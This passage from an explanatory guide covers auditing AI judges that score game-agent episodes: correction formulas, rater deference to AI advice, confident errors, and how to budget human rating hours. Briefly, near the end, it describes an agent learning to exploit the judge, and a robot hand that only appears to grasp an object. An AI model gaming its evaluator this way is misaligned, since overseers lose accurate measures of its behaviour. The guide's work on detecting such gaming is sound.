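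These results may be too pessimistic for the audit described above, because Choi and colleagues used a different correction, which estimates the judge's recall and failure detection separately. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the standard version of that correction.

If the developer pays for the judge's verdicts only to measure success, there is also a best ratio of human ratings to judged episodes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a square-root rule:

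human ratings per judged episode = √((judge's cost × variance of the correction) / (human cost × variance of the judge's scores))

In the first audit example, the two variances are about 0.11 and 0.24. If a human rating costs 75 cents and a judge's verdict costs one cent, the ratio is 0.08, or one human rating for every 13 judged episodes. An audit with 200 human ratings would need only about 2,500 judged episodes, not 10,000. But during training, the judge usually has to score every episode anyway, so the whole evaluation budget can go to human ratings.

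If a developer checks the result after every few ratings and stops when it looks good, an ordinary confidence interval will be too optimistic. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that stay valid however often the developer checks. A simpler solution is to fix the size of the audit in advance.

### Giving raters the judge's advice

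An AI judge can also help people rate faster or more accurately, for example by pointing out when an agent damaged a wall. But raters who see the judge's verdict may accept it without checking, and their ratings then repeat its errors. A similar problem arises when crowdworkers submit a model's answers as their own.

Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of helping raters on the 280 sentences where the AI was least certain. Only one significantly improved individual raters' accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Those raters saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, and they did no worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters.

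When people who had the search results and quotations judged the uncertain sentences, combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this rise may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, the accuracy of unaided raters on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

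Raters can defer to an AI even when its confidence is hidden. Shi and colleagues gave raters three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with a short reason for each. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, groups that saw its answers were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unaided groups. In another arrangement, Gemini split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. On one dataset it filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly checked its work instead of adding their own. The share of Gemini's errors that people corrected fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

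One of the datasets asked whether an AI agent's plan was safe, a task fairly close to judging a game agent. Unaided groups recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. With the two kinds of help, the figures were 81.2% and 84.9%. Differences between the groups of raters may explain part of these gaps, because the researchers did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of the help.

For gameplay, the equivalent of the quotations would be a list of blocks the agent broke, an enlarged view of its inventory, or links to important moments in the recording. Raters should give their own verdict before they see the judge's, an order that Shi and colleagues suggest but did not test. A developer can also measure how much raters defer to the judge by including recordings on which the judge is known to be wrong, then comparing how often raters catch the error with and without the judge's advice.

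Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used a language model to correct human feedback. They trained an agent in a simple driving simulator, with a set of rules standing in for a human rater. The agent's average reward was 28.5 when the rules favoured safe driving and 1.8 when they favoured reckless driving, a drop the researchers report as "nearly 94%". When the rules favoured aggressive driving, the average reward was 5.9, but it rose to 28.5 when the language model Mistral replaced the scores it flagged as biased.

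That is weak evidence that a model can correct real people. No person gave any feedback, and Mistral received data that directly recorded collisions. On a simulated arm, "reckless" feedback led to a better result than unbiased feedback, so the rules did not always measure what their names suggest. A model may also correct a preference that isn't a mistake. A studio may want aggressive drivers in a racing game, and a language model biased toward safe driving would undo the studio's feedback. It seems better to have the model flag suspicious ratings and let a person decide.

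### Errors made with high confidence

If people see only the uncertain cases, nobody checks the judge's confident errors. Suppose a judge is confident about 8,500 of 10,000 episodes, and is wrong about 5% of those and 30% of the other 1,500. People who rate all 1,500 uncertain episodes can correct 450 errors, but 425 errors remain among the confident episodes, and the judge may keep making such errors as training continues.

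PrefVLM and ROVED have a similar weakness, although they use disagreement between two models instead of one model's stated confidence. If the image-matching model and the reward model both give the higher score to a clip of a robot hand that only appears to hold an object, they agree, and no person sees the clip. By default, ROVED reverses a label when the reward model gives it less than a one-in-1,000 chance of being right. If the reward model is wrong, this turns a correct label into an error, again without a person seeing it.

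The remedy is to audit some confident cases at random. In the example, a sample of 100 would contain about five errors on average and would miss them all less than 1% of the time. The developer must then weight the results by the size of each group. If people find errors in 5 of 100 confident episodes and 30 of 100 uncertain ones, the overall error rate is

0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 30% = 8.75%

Pooling the 200 ratings without weights would give 17.5%, which is twice as high.

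Choi and colleagues tested weighted audits by hiding most of the known answers to a benchmark and drawing random samples at each level of confidence. The estimates were accurate on average, even though the models' stated confidence was often far too high. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when the labels were split equally among the levels, and 2.5 points when they were split in proportion to the number of cases in each level. Proportional sampling is therefore a good default for measuring the overall success rate, but it makes sense to add extra uncertain cases when looking for examples to improve the judge.

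### Corrections that go out of date

An audit measures the judge's errors on one version of the agent. In the first audit example, the judge passed 100 of 104 successes and 20 of 96 failures. Suppose the agent later succeeds in 80% of attempts and the judge still passes the same shares of successes and failures. The judge would then pass about 81% of attempts. If the developer still subtracted the 8 points from the earlier audit, the estimate would be 73%, which would understate the agent's improvement by 7 points.

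*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that can allow for this kind of change. Like the method that Choi and colleagues used, it works from recall and failure detection:

success rate = (judge's pass rate − share of failures passed) / (recall − share of failures passed)

With the figures above, this gives (0.81 − 0.21)/(0.96 − 0.21), or 80%. It is correct as long as recall and failure detection stay the same.

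If the agent learns to exploit the judge, the judge's error rates will change. Suppose the true success rate is still 52%, but the judge now passes half of all failures. Its pass rate rises to 74%, and the formula, which still uses the old error rates, gives an estimated success rate of about 71%. No formula based on the old audit can distinguish this from real improvement, so people have to rate some of the new play.

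The robot-arm experiments show that updating matters during training too. In ROVED, the agent's success rate rose and then fell if the researchers never retrained the image-matching model on the new labels. The same happened if they trained it only on labels, without an exercise in which it predicted the robot's action from images of the scene before and after. That exercise needs no human labels, so it can continue as the agent's behaviour changes. It probably helps the model interpret new situations, but it can't teach it that people dislike a new trick.

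### Allocating a fixed number of hours

Suppose a developer has 100 hours of human time, enough for 2,000 ratings at three minutes each. The following split gives each of the main problems some human attention, though no experiment has tested it.

1. **Write the judge's instructions and test them: 15 hours.** Have two people rate 150 recordings separately. Use 50 to adjust the instructions and the other 100 to measure the judge's errors and how often people disagree.
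2. **Decide what the judge is good for.** Use the audit formula to check whether its verdicts make the success rate more precise. Also calculate what share of its passes are wrong. If it fails the second test, don't use it as a reward, even if it remains useful for measurement.
3. **Audit five checkpoints: 25 hours.** Rate 100 random episodes at each, including confident verdicts. With a judge like the one in the first audit example, each audit has a standard error of about 3.4 points.
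4. **Correct the judge during training: 40 hours.** Spend these 800 ratings on uncertain cases, disagreements between judges, and behaviour that has only recently started to pass. Save at least half for the later rounds. Use the ratings to revise the judge or train the reward model, but keep them out of the random audit.
5. **Evaluate the final agent: 20 hours.** Have people who took no part in the earlier steps rate 400 new episodes without seeing the judge's verdicts. The standard error is at most 2.5 points for one agent, and larger for each task if the developer wants separate results.

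If the agent has several tasks, dividing the audit evenly among them is a sensible start. Harder tasks should usually get more ratings, because the judge's errors vary more on them. But *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) found that when the harder questions were also less important and more expensive to label, an even split was within about 1% of the best possible one. In that case, trying to learn a better split during the study wasted some labels and gave slightly worse estimates than the even split.

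The developer should adjust the plan to the pilot's results. If the judge is wrong no more often when it is uncertain than when it is confident, the developer can choose the 800 correction ratings at random. If an audit finds that the share of wrong passes has jumped, the developer should pause training and spend the remaining correction hours on the new behaviour.
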